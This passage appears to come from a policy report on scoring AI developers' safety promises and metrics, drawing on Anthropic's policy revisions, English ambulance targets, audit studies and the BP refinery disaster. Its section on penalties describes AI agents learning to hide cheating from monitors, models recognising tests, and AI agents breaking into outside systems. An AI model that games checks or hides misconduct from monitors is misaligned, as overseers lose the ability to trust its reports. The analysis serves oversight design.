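A scorecard that counted only broken promises would favor firms that promise little or nothing. DeepSeek, which did not make the Seoul commitments, would beat Mistral, which did, although neither has a framework. Anthropic would do badly because it has made many specific promises and publishes a dated log of its changes, which makes its retreats easy to find. Google DeepMind would lose no points for dropping a hold that it had only said "may" happen.

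Firms held to their promises would soon learn to make them vague, and some may be doing so already. Anthropic describes the safety goals in its new policy's roadmap as "not hard commitments". Williams and Freund worry that other firms will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

Penalties can also make a firm less willing to find out about its models. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. A promise with a calendar date doesn't have this problem, because the deadline doesn't depend on what the firm tests or declares.

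#### Scoring what firms promise as well as what they keep

A scorecard could start with a fixed list of promises that every firm should make. A firm would gain one point for each promise it keeps, lose *p* points for each one it breaks, and get nothing for each one it never makes. Three invented firms and a list of ten promises show the effect of this scoring.

| Firm | Promises made | Promises kept | Share kept | Points if *p* = 0 | Points if *p* = 1 |
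|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 8 | 6 | 75% | 6 | 4 |
| Cautious | 2 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | None to count | 0 | 0 |

The cautious firm ranks first by the share of promises kept, but the ambitious firm has kept three times as many. The ambitious firm also has the higher score in points unless the penalty exceeds two points per broken promise.

The size of the penalty also determines when a firm gains by promising. If a firm has a chance *q* of keeping a promise and loses *p* points for breaking it, making the promise earns the firm *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) points on average, so it gains only if *q* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). With no penalty, a firm gains even from promises it will probably break. With a penalty of one point, it gains only if it is more likely than not to keep the promise, and with three points it must be more than 75% sure. A penalty of about one point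 seems reasonable for a late report. A higher one would suit promises that other people rely on, such as one to warn victims.

Someone still has to choose which promises to list, and a firm could dispute the choice. The scorecard's makers could limit such disputes by including only promises that at least two competitors have made. They should also require each promise to specify an action, a deadline and a way to check it.

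Anthropic has made one promise that comes close to ruling out dominated choices. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which it could match at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to do so. Williams and Freund want other firms to copy the promise. It would deserve a high score for content but be hard to check, because Anthropic judges both the evidence and the effort.

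#### Counting withdrawn promises

A firm about to miss a deadline could cancel it. To prevent this, a scorecard could count a withdrawn promise as broken unless the firm gave notice before the promise was due. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends a similar distinction in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He criticises Anthropic for abandoning its commitments but writes that openly breaking them is better than "silently breaking them later", and especially better than quietly changing the policy just before a release.

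A firm should announce changes to its safety policy well before they take effect. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without advance notice. It did so in February 2026, when version 3.0 took effect the day it was published. A scorecard could require 90 days' notice and judge any model released during those 90 days by the old version.

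In an earlier change, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, its security standard for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard already didn't cover threats from insiders working for a state with very advanced methods, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 that month. It argued that attackers were more likely to use a jailbreak than to steal the model, which may be correct. But under a 90-day rule, it would have had to meet the earlier, stricter standard or break its promise.

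The rule can't show whether Anthropic broke its pledge to pause. The company says it changed the policy before reaching the levels that required the most demanding safeguards, so the pledge hadn't yet required a pause, but this is hard to check because the thresholds are ambiguous. A scorecard should therefore record the pledge as withdrawn, with the date, and stop giving Anthropic credit for it. Any firm could withdraw all its promises this way, but its score for content would then fall to zero.

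#### Legal duties as a common minimum

The law can stop firms from benefiting from making no promises. New York and Illinois will soon require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, as California already does, and Illinois will also require a yearly audit by an independent third party. A covered developer can't avoid a bad score by having no framework, and a scorecard can count each legal duty as a promise by every covered firm.

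But the laws mostly require firms to describe their methods and let the firms decide how strict to be. METR (2025), comparing SB 53 with the EU's Code of Practice, notes that the Code calls for a "high-level description" of a firm's processes. The Code also commits its signatories to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which could rule out the weakest frameworks if the EU enforces that commitment.

Legal penalties may also make ambitious promises riskier, because a firm that promises more in its legal framework has more ways to violate it. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. One good reason to keep them apart is that the laws define catastrophic risk more broadly than the policy does. But a regulator might be unable to fine Anthropic for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. A scorecard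 therefore still has to track promises that go beyond the legal minimum.

### Which changes of policy are legitimate?

Firms should revise their safety policies as they learn more. Williams and Freund argue that it is better for a firm to be honest about its limits than to keep a promise on paper that it won't follow. An outsider can ask four questions about a revision:

- Did the firm give notice before the promise came due?
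- Does its reason depend on something it learned after making the promise?
- Did it say plainly what became weaker?
- Was it on course to keep the promise when it made the change?

Firms rarely publish enough to answer the last question. Anthropic recognises the problem, at least for its safety roadmap, where it says it will try not to lower a goal "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. A firm could let readers check such a statement by regularly publishing its progress, which would show whether it dropped a goal soon after falling behind.

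Anthropic's change to its testing schedule in October 2024 looks legitimate. It had required a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had led staff to test often rather than thoroughly. A firm might well discover this problem only by trying the schedule, and Anthropic recorded the change and the reason in its log. Outsiders could check the reason by seeing whether the later tests were more thorough.

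Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause is a mixed case. The company explained the change openly, and its difficulty in measuring dangerous capabilities was partly new information. But it already knew it had competitors when it made the pledge, and it gave no notice before withdrawing it.

OpenAI may provide a clearer test. On 18 August 2026, the day it announced its pause, it also said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company has good reason to revise it, since much of the framework dates from 2023 and OpenAI's models are only now reaching the highest thresholds. But this is also when a weaker rule would benefit the company most. A scorecard should judge Astra by the version in force when OpenAI found that the model might be Critical, and apply any weaker requirements only to later models.

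## How could firms game these metrics, and what would stop them?

A firm that rewrites a promise just before its deadline improves its score without making anyone safer. Firms could game every metric described so far in similar ways, and doing so is often easier than actually improving safety.

### Why effort moves to what is measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The tasks compete for the worker's attention, so extra pay for a measured task draws effort away from the others. If schools pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, the teachers may drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing. Sometimes the employer does best to pay a flat wage, even when it can measure one task well.

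A developer's security staff face the same incentive. They can fix flaws that outsiders report, which a scorecard times, or look for unreported flaws, which it doesn't measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the model to AI agents, and its formula applies equally well to a firm. Let *w* be a task's true value, *r* the reward the score gives for it, and λ how much the score drives decisions, from 0 to 1. The firm then acts as if a measured task were worth λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)*w*.

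Suppose the two tasks are equally valuable, with *w* and *r* both 1, and the score drives half the firm's decisions. The firm then gives fixing reported flaws a weight of 1 and searching for new ones a weight of ½. If the benefit of each task grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, the firm puts 80% of its hours into fixing and 20% into searching. The total benefit is about 5% lower than it would be with an even split, which is the best division of hours.

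This assumes that total hours stay the same. If the scorecard also led the firm to spend one-ninth more hours on security, the total benefit would return to its old level, and any further increase in hours would be a gain. But the search for new flaws would get as many hours as before only if total hours rose two and a half times.

One remedy in Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper is to assign easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones to different people. A developer could give the search for unreported flaws its own team and budget, so that those staff couldn't be moved to clear a backlog of reports with timed responses.

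*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail once people start to act on it. The examples in the last column apply these categories to AI developers.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also selects for luck | The firm with the fastest fixes happened to receive easy flaws |
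| Extremal | The measure stops tracking the goal at extreme values | A firm cuts its time to fix from two days to two hours by skipping tests |
| Causal | Whoever uses the measure changes what made it informative | A scorecard's makers persuade every firm to open a rapid-response desk, so speed no longer shows who has a good security team |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals manipulates the measure | A firm grades a dangerous flaw as minor |

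*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with a team that drafts basketball players by height alone. This kind is the easiest to correct, because evaluators can expect extreme scores to be partly luck and discount them. Most of this section concerns the adversarial kind, but a suspicious figure doesn't prove that a firm has manipulated anything. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that assigning a failure to one of the four kinds requires evidence of the mechanism as well as the symptom.

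### What happened with ambulance targets in England

From 2002, the government gave each English ambulance service a rating of zero to three stars. One of the main tests was whether the service reached 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. A zero rating put the chief executive's job at risk.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that inspectors found staff in about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of responses should have declined gradually from one minute to the next, but in some services the corrections left a spike just below eight minutes and a gap just above it.

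Hospitals gamed their waiting-time targets too. Nine hospital trusts improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, and five of these cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders. Auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 of its patients lost their vision as a result.

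The targets also worked, at least in part. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that only 3 ambulance services met the eight-minute target in 2000–01, but 26 of 31 did in 2004–05. The inspectors estimated that the largest corrections added no more than 6 percentage points to a service's figure, compared with improvements of up to 20 points.

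That estimate covers only altered times. Services also decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category varied fivefold between services. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues regraded calls to suit the response time, though inspectors found hard evidence of this at only one. Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from how services classified calls.

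Services also shifted effort away from less urgent calls. The standard for reaching those calls counted for less in the ratings, and for six months it didn't count at all. The number of services that met it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 7 in 2004–05.

Wales had the same eight-minute target but no star ratings. When its ambulance service kept missing the target, the government lowered the required share of calls reached in time to 65% and then 60%. Scotland also had no star ratings, and its service reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that organisations probably won't take a measure seriously if they have no reason to game it, so anyone who designs an effective measure has to plan for gaming from the start. This is a good reply to the case for weak incentives, because a scorecard that no firm bothered to game would probably change very little.

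LSE's *Improving public services ambitious targets tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of Bevan's research, adds that targets with sanctions can work if they accurately measure something managers can't easily manipulate. It counts ambulance response times as a success, which seems too favorable. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that services later sent several vehicles to the same call to ensure one arrived in time, and called off one in four vehicles before they arrived.

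A pass mark gives those who beat it comfortably a reason to relax. If officials base next year's target on this year's results, managers hold back to keep the next target low. Bevan and Hood quote a remark about Soviet factories that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". A scorecard can avoid the pass-mark problem by showing how many days a firm took as well as whether it met the deadline. A peer floor reduces the incentive to hold back, because a firm's standard depends mainly on what its competitors do.

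### Faster figures without faster fixes

An invented firm receives nine serious vulnerability reports in a year. It could improve its median time to fix without protecting its users any sooner:

| What the firm does | Days that count towards its score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 6, 9, 12, 20, 30, 45, 60, 90, 120 | 30 |
| Starts the clock when staff confirm the flaw, five days after the report | 1, 4, 7, 15, 25, 40, 55, 85, 115 | 25 |
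| Grades the three slowest as minor, or rejects them | 6, 9, 12, 20, 30, 45 | 16 |
| Blocks only the reported example on day 2 and closes each case | 2, nine times | 2 |

The narrow block is the most effective of these tricks and may be the hardest to spot, because the firm has done something by day 2. Testing new variants of the attack exposes it, but requires a larger test.

To prevent firms from starting the clock late, an independent body can record the date of each report. Researchers would send reports to the firm through that body or copy it in. The firm shouldn't hold the only record, because its staff could change it, as happened in England's ambulance service. A 2005 review moved the official start of the ambulance clock to the moment a call reached the control room, which left less to staff judgement. Yet Bevan and Hamblin report that between April 2005 and July 2006, control-room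 staff in Wiltshire changed the recorded times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls.

The independent body would need secure storage and staff who could handle dangerous material. It would miss flaws that the firm finds itself and reports that researchers send only to the firm, including those under bug bounty agreements that forbid sharing. A cheaper option is for researchers to announce the date of each report without the details, as Google Project Zero does. That works for a well-known team but less well for an unknown researcher, because nobody can check the researcher's claim to have sent a valid report.

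Rejected reports need a different remedy, since accurate timing doesn't help once a firm has closed a report. Firms could publish how many reports they received, accepted, rejected and closed as duplicates, by severity. They already have these numbers, so publishing them would take little work. But a high rejection rate may only mean that a firm gets many worthless AI-written reports. An outside expert could check by rereading a random sample of the rejections. If all 60 rejections in a sample were justified, one could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the firm's rejections were wrong. The expert could also regrade a sample of the flaws that the firm rated minor.

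The people running a scorecard could also send test reports. A firm would agree in advance to receive a few each year without knowing when they would come or who would send them. Testers posing as ordinary researchers would report real flaws they had found but not yet disclosed, and time the response. If a firm mishandled one in five reports from unknown researchers, ten test reports would have about an 89% chance of revealing at least one failure.

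There seems to be no published trial of this with AI developers. The nearest support is a theoretical paper by Rahman, which *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises. Rahman argues that someone who employs a monitor should secretly and randomly change what there is to see, then check whether the monitor reports it.

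Test reports are expensive because they have to contain real flaws. A firm would be right to reject a fake one, and checking it would waste its engineers' time. Testers would also have to report a serious flaw quickly, even if that disrupted their schedule. A firm might learn to recognise the testers' style, so the scorecard would need many different senders. Even so, test reports are probably the best way to find out how a firm treats people with no reputation or audience.

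The ambulance inspectors looked for a spike by using the pattern of responses between seven and eight minutes to predict how many there should have been between eight and nine, then comparing the prediction with the records. This would be less useful for developers, because a developer has far fewer reports than an ambulance service has calls. Many software vendors also honestly finish repairs just before a disclosure deadline, which produces the same spike.

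### Known tests and empty reports

A developer can raise its score on a safeguard test by training its filters on that test. FAR.AI adapted most of its attack components from public sources, so any developer could collect them. This training has some benefit, since a peer floor is meant to get firms to block known attacks. But the score is then weak evidence of how well the filters block attacks the developer hasn't seen.

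A firm can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be about two standard deviations above their true level. To prevent this, a scorecard's makers could test only the version that customers get, and buy access through ordinary accounts so that the firm can't supply a special version. Firms might block these accounts for breaking their terms of use, so the makers would need permission to test without identifying their accounts.

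Private test questions help only for a while, because the developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers and can read every question a tester sends. Test makers therefore have to write new questions regularly, which takes experts' time and makes results harder to compare from year to year. Repeating some old questions alongside the new ones would show whether a firm's model does suspiciously well on those the firm has already seen.

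Secrecy also makes it harder for a firm to dispute an unfair result. For public services, Bevan and Hood suggest a compromise of publishing the procedure from the start and the details afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are working. Whoever runs a safeguard scorecard could publish its rules in advance and its questions after retiring them.

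None of this helps if the model can tell it is being tested. Hochberg recalls an experiment in which the researcher Ofria kept removing digital organisms that copied themselves too quickly. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stopped copying until it was over. Language models often recognise tests too, so testers should make their requests look like ordinary use and compare the results with samples of real conversations.

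The easiest way to game a metric that tracks kept promises is to promise less. Scoring firms against a fixed list of promises would mostly prevent this. A subtler way is to keep a promise in form only. For example, a firm can publish a safety report on the day of a release but leave out everything important, much as Soviet factories met output targets while neglecting quality. An outsider could check each report for a few essentials, such as which tests the firm ran, on which version and with what results. This check would take perhaps a day per report and would reveal missing information but not false information.

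### Silence and not looking

A firm can improve its average disclosure delay by quickly announcing events that hardly matter. Suppose it takes 60 days to disclose a serious break-in and two days to disclose each of nine trivial events. Its average delay is under 8 days and its median is 2. A threshold for what counts as an incident excludes most of the trivial events, and listing each case separately makes the rest easy to see.

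A firm that says nothing is much harder to detect. Let *D* be the reputational and legal harm to the firm from promptly admitting an incident, *L* the harm if someone else exposes it, and *s* the chance of exposure. The expected harm from silence is *sL*, so the firm does better by staying silent whenever *s* is less than *D*/*L*. If exposure does five times as much harm as admission, that means whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. That chance may often be low. None of the victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed its models' break-ins. Hochberg cites a 2000 review estimating that between 50% and 96% of adverse events in medicine went unreported.

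Not looking is even safer for the firm. It can truthfully say that it didn't know, which lowers *L*, and its employees have nothing to leak, which lowers *s*. It also gets a perfect record on disclosure delay, because the clock starts at discovery. Late discovery can improve a firm's score even when there is no sign that it avoided looking, as in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Hochberg, OpenAI recognised the intruders as its own agents only after Hugging Face had announced the incident. Any time OpenAI lost by not noticing them sooner wouldn't count towards its disclosure delay.

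#### Can penalties make concealment worse?

Hochberg's paper examines a related problem in training AI models. An agent earns a reward of 1 for passing a task. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat secretly, or report that the task is impossible. The developer then penalizes cheating by taking away the reward whenever a monitor catches it.

Suppose that cheating reduces the agent's net reward by 0.05, that hiding it reduces the reward by another 0.05, and that the monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 30% of hidden cheating. Before the penalty, open cheating yields 0.95 and hidden cheating 0.90, so the agent cheats openly. After the penalty, open cheating yields an expected 1 − 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.05, while hidden cheating yields 1 − 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.60. The agent now does best to hide its cheating on a task it can't solve honestly. The monitor raises fewer alarms, so the developer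 may think the penalty has worked.

The penalty makes hidden cheating more attractive than open cheating whenever the difference in detection rates exceeds the cost of hiding. With these costs, the penalty stops cheating on impossible tasks only if the monitor catches more than 90% of hidden cheating. A fine on top of the lost reward can also work, but in one of Hochberg's examples it would have to exceed 8.7 times the reward. The ordinary penalty does restore honest work on tasks the agent is confident it can solve.

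Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs of two small language models that wrote code. In 119 runs, the model got a low score from a probe, a detector for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. But in 75 of these, the model's code passed a visible test over 10 percentage points more often than it passed the full set of tests. A second check, which ran the same text through a frozen copy of the original model, flagged 52 of the 119. Of the 67 it did not flag, 33 had a gap of that size.

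So a clean score from a monitor is weak evidence of good behaviour, but the data do not show that penalties cause concealment. Hochberg reports gaps of more than 30 points in 21 of 29 runs with no penalty and in only 13 of 90 runs with the largest penalty. Hochberg adds that nobody has tested whether the model's conditions hold for real language models.

The paper's comparison of payoffs applies to firms, which can also weigh the gains from hiding an incident against the losses. A scorecard that penalizes known incidents makes hiding them more attractive, unless hiding is expensive or outsiders are likely to find out. The paper's account of how concealment spreads applies less well, because the agent in the model drifts towards hidden cheating over many rounds of trial and error, while a firm has only a few serious incidents a year. Managers can also plan concealment from the start, or rule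 it out on principle or for fear of the law. The paper therefore gives a reason to worry about penalties, but it doesn't estimate how many firms would hide incidents.

It also supports choosing metrics that firms can improve at little expense. In the model, penalties restore honest work where that work benefits the firm. Most large developers can afford to fix flaws faster, so a poor score should push them towards real repairs. Admitting an incident can hurt a firm much more than fixing flaws faster, so disclosure delay is more vulnerable to gaming.

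#### Making honesty pay

Hochberg finds two alternatives that don't always favour concealment: removing the reward for cheating and paying for honest reports. A scorecard can do something like the first by not counting a year without reported incidents as a perfect record. A firm that reported none would get no score for disclosure delay unless it showed how hard it had looked, for instance by publishing the share of its agents' activity that its monitors cover.

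A scorecard could give credit for incidents that a firm finds and discloses without outside pressure, but firms would then have a reason to report trivial ones. Similarly, in Hochberg's model, an agent that earns a reward for calling a task impossible may say so about tasks it could solve, so the developer has to check a sample of the agent's reports. Whoever runs the scorecard would have to check a sample of the firms' reports too.

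Hochberg also suggests comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. If the independent monitor is better at spotting hidden cheating and catches more of it, the agent may be hiding its cheating from the training monitor. Data from English hospitals allow a rough version of this test. Officially, 96% of emergency patients in 2004–05 spent less than four hours in the department, but in a survey only 77% of patients said they had. Some patients may have misremembered, so the 19-point gap doesn't prove gaming, but it is a good reason to check the records. For AI developers, someone could compare a firm's own list of incidents with reports from victims, cloud companies and government testers. This would require little beyond staff time, but it would miss any incident that only the developer could have noticed.

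Outsiders could also run drills. With the firm's general consent but without announcing the date, they would stage a harmless imitation of a break-in by one of the firm's AI agents and time how long staff took to notice. Of all these measures, drills test most directly whether a firm is watching for such incidents. They need careful isolation, because several of the real incidents of 2026 began as tests that turned out to have an internet connection. A firm could still game the drills by tuning its alarms to the kind of event they use.

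### Who checks the firm's records?

The firm still controls some of the evidence under all of these measures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent experts check developers' safety claims with secure access to confidential material, including governance records and interviews with staff. It describes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the firm only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

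An audit of these metrics could be much narrower. The auditor would compare the firm's published dates with its incoming mail, repair ticket history and internal messages about incidents. This might take weeks instead of months. It should catch altered dates and omitted reports. It could miss a decision managers made in conversation, and it can't find an incident that left no trace because nobody was monitoring.

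An audit's reliability depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years and barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row. Even so, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the standard. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, often less than it would have cost to take the measurements. Auditors and plants said a report could be bought for as little as $200 to $300.

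For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants then cut their pollution, with the dirtiest improving the most.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered, and a pollution reading is easier to repeat than a review of an AI company. But the result is a warning about any law that requires AI developers to be audited and lets them pick the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between industry and auditing, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In Gujarat, conflict-of-interest rules like the first two weren't enough. A central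 fund would need contributions from every developer, including those that would rather not be audited.

Employees can reveal things that auditors miss. In 2006, whistleblowers at one English ambulance service contacted the health service's fraud investigators, and an audit then found that 6 of 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately. Some had started the clock late, and others had regraded calls after the ambulance arrived. Protecting whistleblowers puts little burden on society, though it can lead to legal costs and some false accusations. It works best against a deliberate cover-up that many people know about. It is less effective if only two or three people know, because the firm can easily guess who talked, and it doesn't help with incidents that nobody at the firm has noticed.

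Exposure must also have consequences. Auditors found the same practice at Wiltshire up to three years after inspectors had identified it as one of the worst offenders, and the service had changed leaders at least twice in between. If a firm falsifies data, the scorecard's publisher could withhold the firm's score for a year and announce why.

### How to score missing data

Firms can also withhold their figures. Suppose four firms take 10, 20, 40 and 80 days to fix a typical flaw, and a scorecard fills each blank with the average of the published figures. The two slowest firms score better by publishing nothing. The average of the remaining figures is then 15 days, so the firm that takes 20 withholds its figure too. Only the fastest firm still publishes, and all four firms receive a score of 10 days.

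If the scorecard instead treats every blank as 90 days, each of the four gains by publishing its real figure. Missing data should therefore score as the worst plausible value. The scorecard's makers have to announce this rule in advance, so that firms have time to collect the data and can't claim the rule was invented to embarrass them.

The worst plausible value should come from evidence. For time to fix, it could be the longest recorded time a comparable developer took to fix a flaw of the same severity. For disclosure delay, it could be the longest delay that the known dates allow. Anthropic's fourth incident, for example, would count as a 39-day delay until the company published the date it found out.

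Hochberg's software instead returns an inconclusive result when evidence is missing. That is right for a scientist, who shouldn't draw conclusions from missing evidence, but on a scorecard it would let a firm hide bad results by not reporting them. The scorecard's makers can address both concerns by giving missing results the worst score and clearly marking that score as an assumption.

The rule is harsh on small firms that lack the staff to collect data, and on firms that have promised confidentiality to a customer or researcher. A short form would help small firms. An auditor could confirm the number of days in confidential cases without releasing anything else.

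The rule also doesn't catch a firm that doesn't look for problems, because that firm can truthfully report zero. A firm that can no longer leave a blank may invent a figure instead. Ambulance staff had to enter a time for every call, and some made up times just under eight minutes. A scorecard that adopts the rule therefore needs someone to check the figures against the firm's records, at least for a random sample of cases.

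## How well do these metrics stand in for safety?

Even if every firm reports honestly and auditors have confirmed the figures, a firm that fixes flaws in ten days might be no safer than one that takes sixty. Treating the faster firm as safer relies on three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it means for time to fix | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The figure reflects how fast the firm really repairs flaws | Someone independent repeats the measurement and gets a similar result |
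| Effect | Faster repair means that attackers do less damage | Comparisons of damage at fast and slow firms, or before and after a firm speeds up |
| Carry-over | A firm that repairs flaws quickly also handles other dangers well | Separate measurements of those dangers at the same firms |

Accuracy is the easiest to check, but even an accurate figure can mislead if a firm receives few reports. The invented firm from the discussion of gaming made nine repairs, which took between 6 and 120 days, with a median of 30. If those nine are a random sample of how the firm works, its true median could be between 9 and 90 days, at about 96% confidence, so a rival with a reported median of 45 days might well be faster.

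### Does faster repair prevent harm?

Repairing a flaw quickly prevents harm only if an attacker would have used it in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held software flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw is about 1% within 60 days and 0.2% within 10. A firm that repaired a hundred such flaws in 10 days instead of 60 would prevent less than one rediscovery on average.

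The benefit is probably larger now, because the estimate dates from when people and simpler tools found the flaws, and AI systems now search for them too. Researchers now report several times as many severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more. If rediscovery were ten times as fast, the same improvement would prevent seven or eight rediscoveries per hundred flaws. Nobody seems to know the rediscovery rate for jailbreaks, which people can share as easily as any other text.

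Attackers may also have used a flaw for a long time before anyone reports it. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that attackers exploited undisclosed flaws for an average of 312 days before the flaws became public. Time to fix covers only the period after the report, and even an instant repair can't undo the earlier damage.

#### Predicting breaches from outside

A more direct test is to see whether organisations with poor security upkeep later suffer more breaches. Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), tried to predict incidents using only what outsiders can see of an organisation's network. They collected 258 measurements of three kinds:

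- five signs of poor upkeep, such as website certificates that browsers don't trust and mail servers that anyone can use to send spam
- daily counts of the organisation's internet addresses on eleven blacklists for spam, phishing and scanning, along with statistics on how those counts changed
- the size of the network.

They matched these measurements with more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from mid-2013 to the end of 2014, most of them attacks on websites. They trained a program on roughly the earlier half of the incidents and tested whether it could tell the later victims from a random selection of other organisations. It flagged 90% of the victims and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. On the largest of the three incident databases, it did about as well when forecasting up to a year ahead.

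For each organisation, the team measured how long its blacklist counts stayed well above their own average and how often they rose that high again. Long spells suggest that staff are slow to clean up infected machines, and victims tended to have longer ones. The most relevant result is that the length and frequency of these spells mattered about twice as much in the program's predictions as the number of infected machines. Used alone, the statistics on changes in the counts predicted incidents better than any other group of measurements. The five signs of poor upkeep were the weakest predictors on their own, but they added a lot when combined with the others.

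This is encouraging for time to fix, but the study measured the clean-up of infected machines, which is a different job from repairing the reported flaws an AI scorecard would track. The study also can't show that slow clean-up caused the breaches, because an understaffed security team could cause both. If so, a firm that sped up its repairs without strengthening the team might suffer as many breaches as before.

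Two authors were affiliated with QuadMetrics, a security ratings company, and the paper suggests commercial uses for the method, such as vetting suppliers and pricing insurance. These two authors therefore had a stake in the result, although the incident reports came from outside databases.

The error rates also make the program seem more reliable than it is, because breaches are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 organisations suffer an incident. The program would flag 90 of them and 990 of the others, so only about 8% of the flagged organisations would have an incident. They would still be about 75 times as likely to have one as the organisations it didn't flag. The flags are very useful to an insurer with thousands of customers, but they are weak grounds for accusing any one firm of being unsafe.

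Outside measurements could be harder to interpret for AI developers that rent their computers. When hackers defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, Liu and colleagues had to assess the whole network of the city's hosting company because they couldn't separate the city's part. A scorecard that used this method on a small developer might measure its cloud provider instead.

### The refinery with its "best ever" injury rate

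On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid shot out of a vent, an idling truck ignited the vapour, and the explosions killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up and paid for an outside inquiry led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The inquiry's report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) is a classic warning against assuming that a good record on one kind of danger carries over to others.

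The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety covers leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and other conditions that can lead to fires and explosions. Before the disaster, BP mainly used injury rates to judge process safety at its US refineries. These rates had improved, which gave the company what the panel called "a false sense of confidence".

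In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery told a visiting executive that the site had its "best ever" injury rate. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), which investigated the explosion there, found that BP's executives relied too heavily on such statistics. The executives considered intervening further but didn't, because injury rates had improved. Yet accidents at the refinery had killed three people in 2004, and its 2005 safety plan listed a death at the site within 18 months as a key risk.

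BP had better indicators. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP's yearly count of leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of process safety tasks that Texas City completed fell from 95% to 79%, against a target of 90%. These tasks included repairs and other corrections that staff had identified in earlier inspections and investigations. The process safety manager said that completion had fallen since 2003, when BP stopped counting it towards bonuses.

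The share of safety tasks completed is similar to time to fix, since both show whether a firm corrects problems it knows about. The BP case is therefore a strong argument against using injury rates to judge the risk of an explosion, but it gives some support to tracking repairs, as long as the repairs concern the danger being judged. Using xAI's response times for ordinary security bugs to judge how safely Grok behaves would repeat BP's mistake of judging one danger by a measure of another.

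Even the figures for completed tasks may have been too favourable. The refinery's maintenance software let staff close a repair order without repairing anything.

One disaster can't show how often plants with good injury rates are seriously dangerous. Investigators already knew which refinery had exploded when they looked for warnings, and other plants with the same warnings may never have had a disaster. The Baker panel found significant problems with process safety culture at all five of BP's US refineries, not only the one that exploded.

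### Why small failures may not predict large ones

Small and large failures often have different causes, so preventing small ones may not prevent large ones. A worker may slip because the floor is wet, while a tower may overflow because a gauge is faulty. Large failures are also so rare that managers seldom learn from experience whether their precautions work. A manager can save money for years by neglecting those precautions, and may have left by the time something goes wrong.

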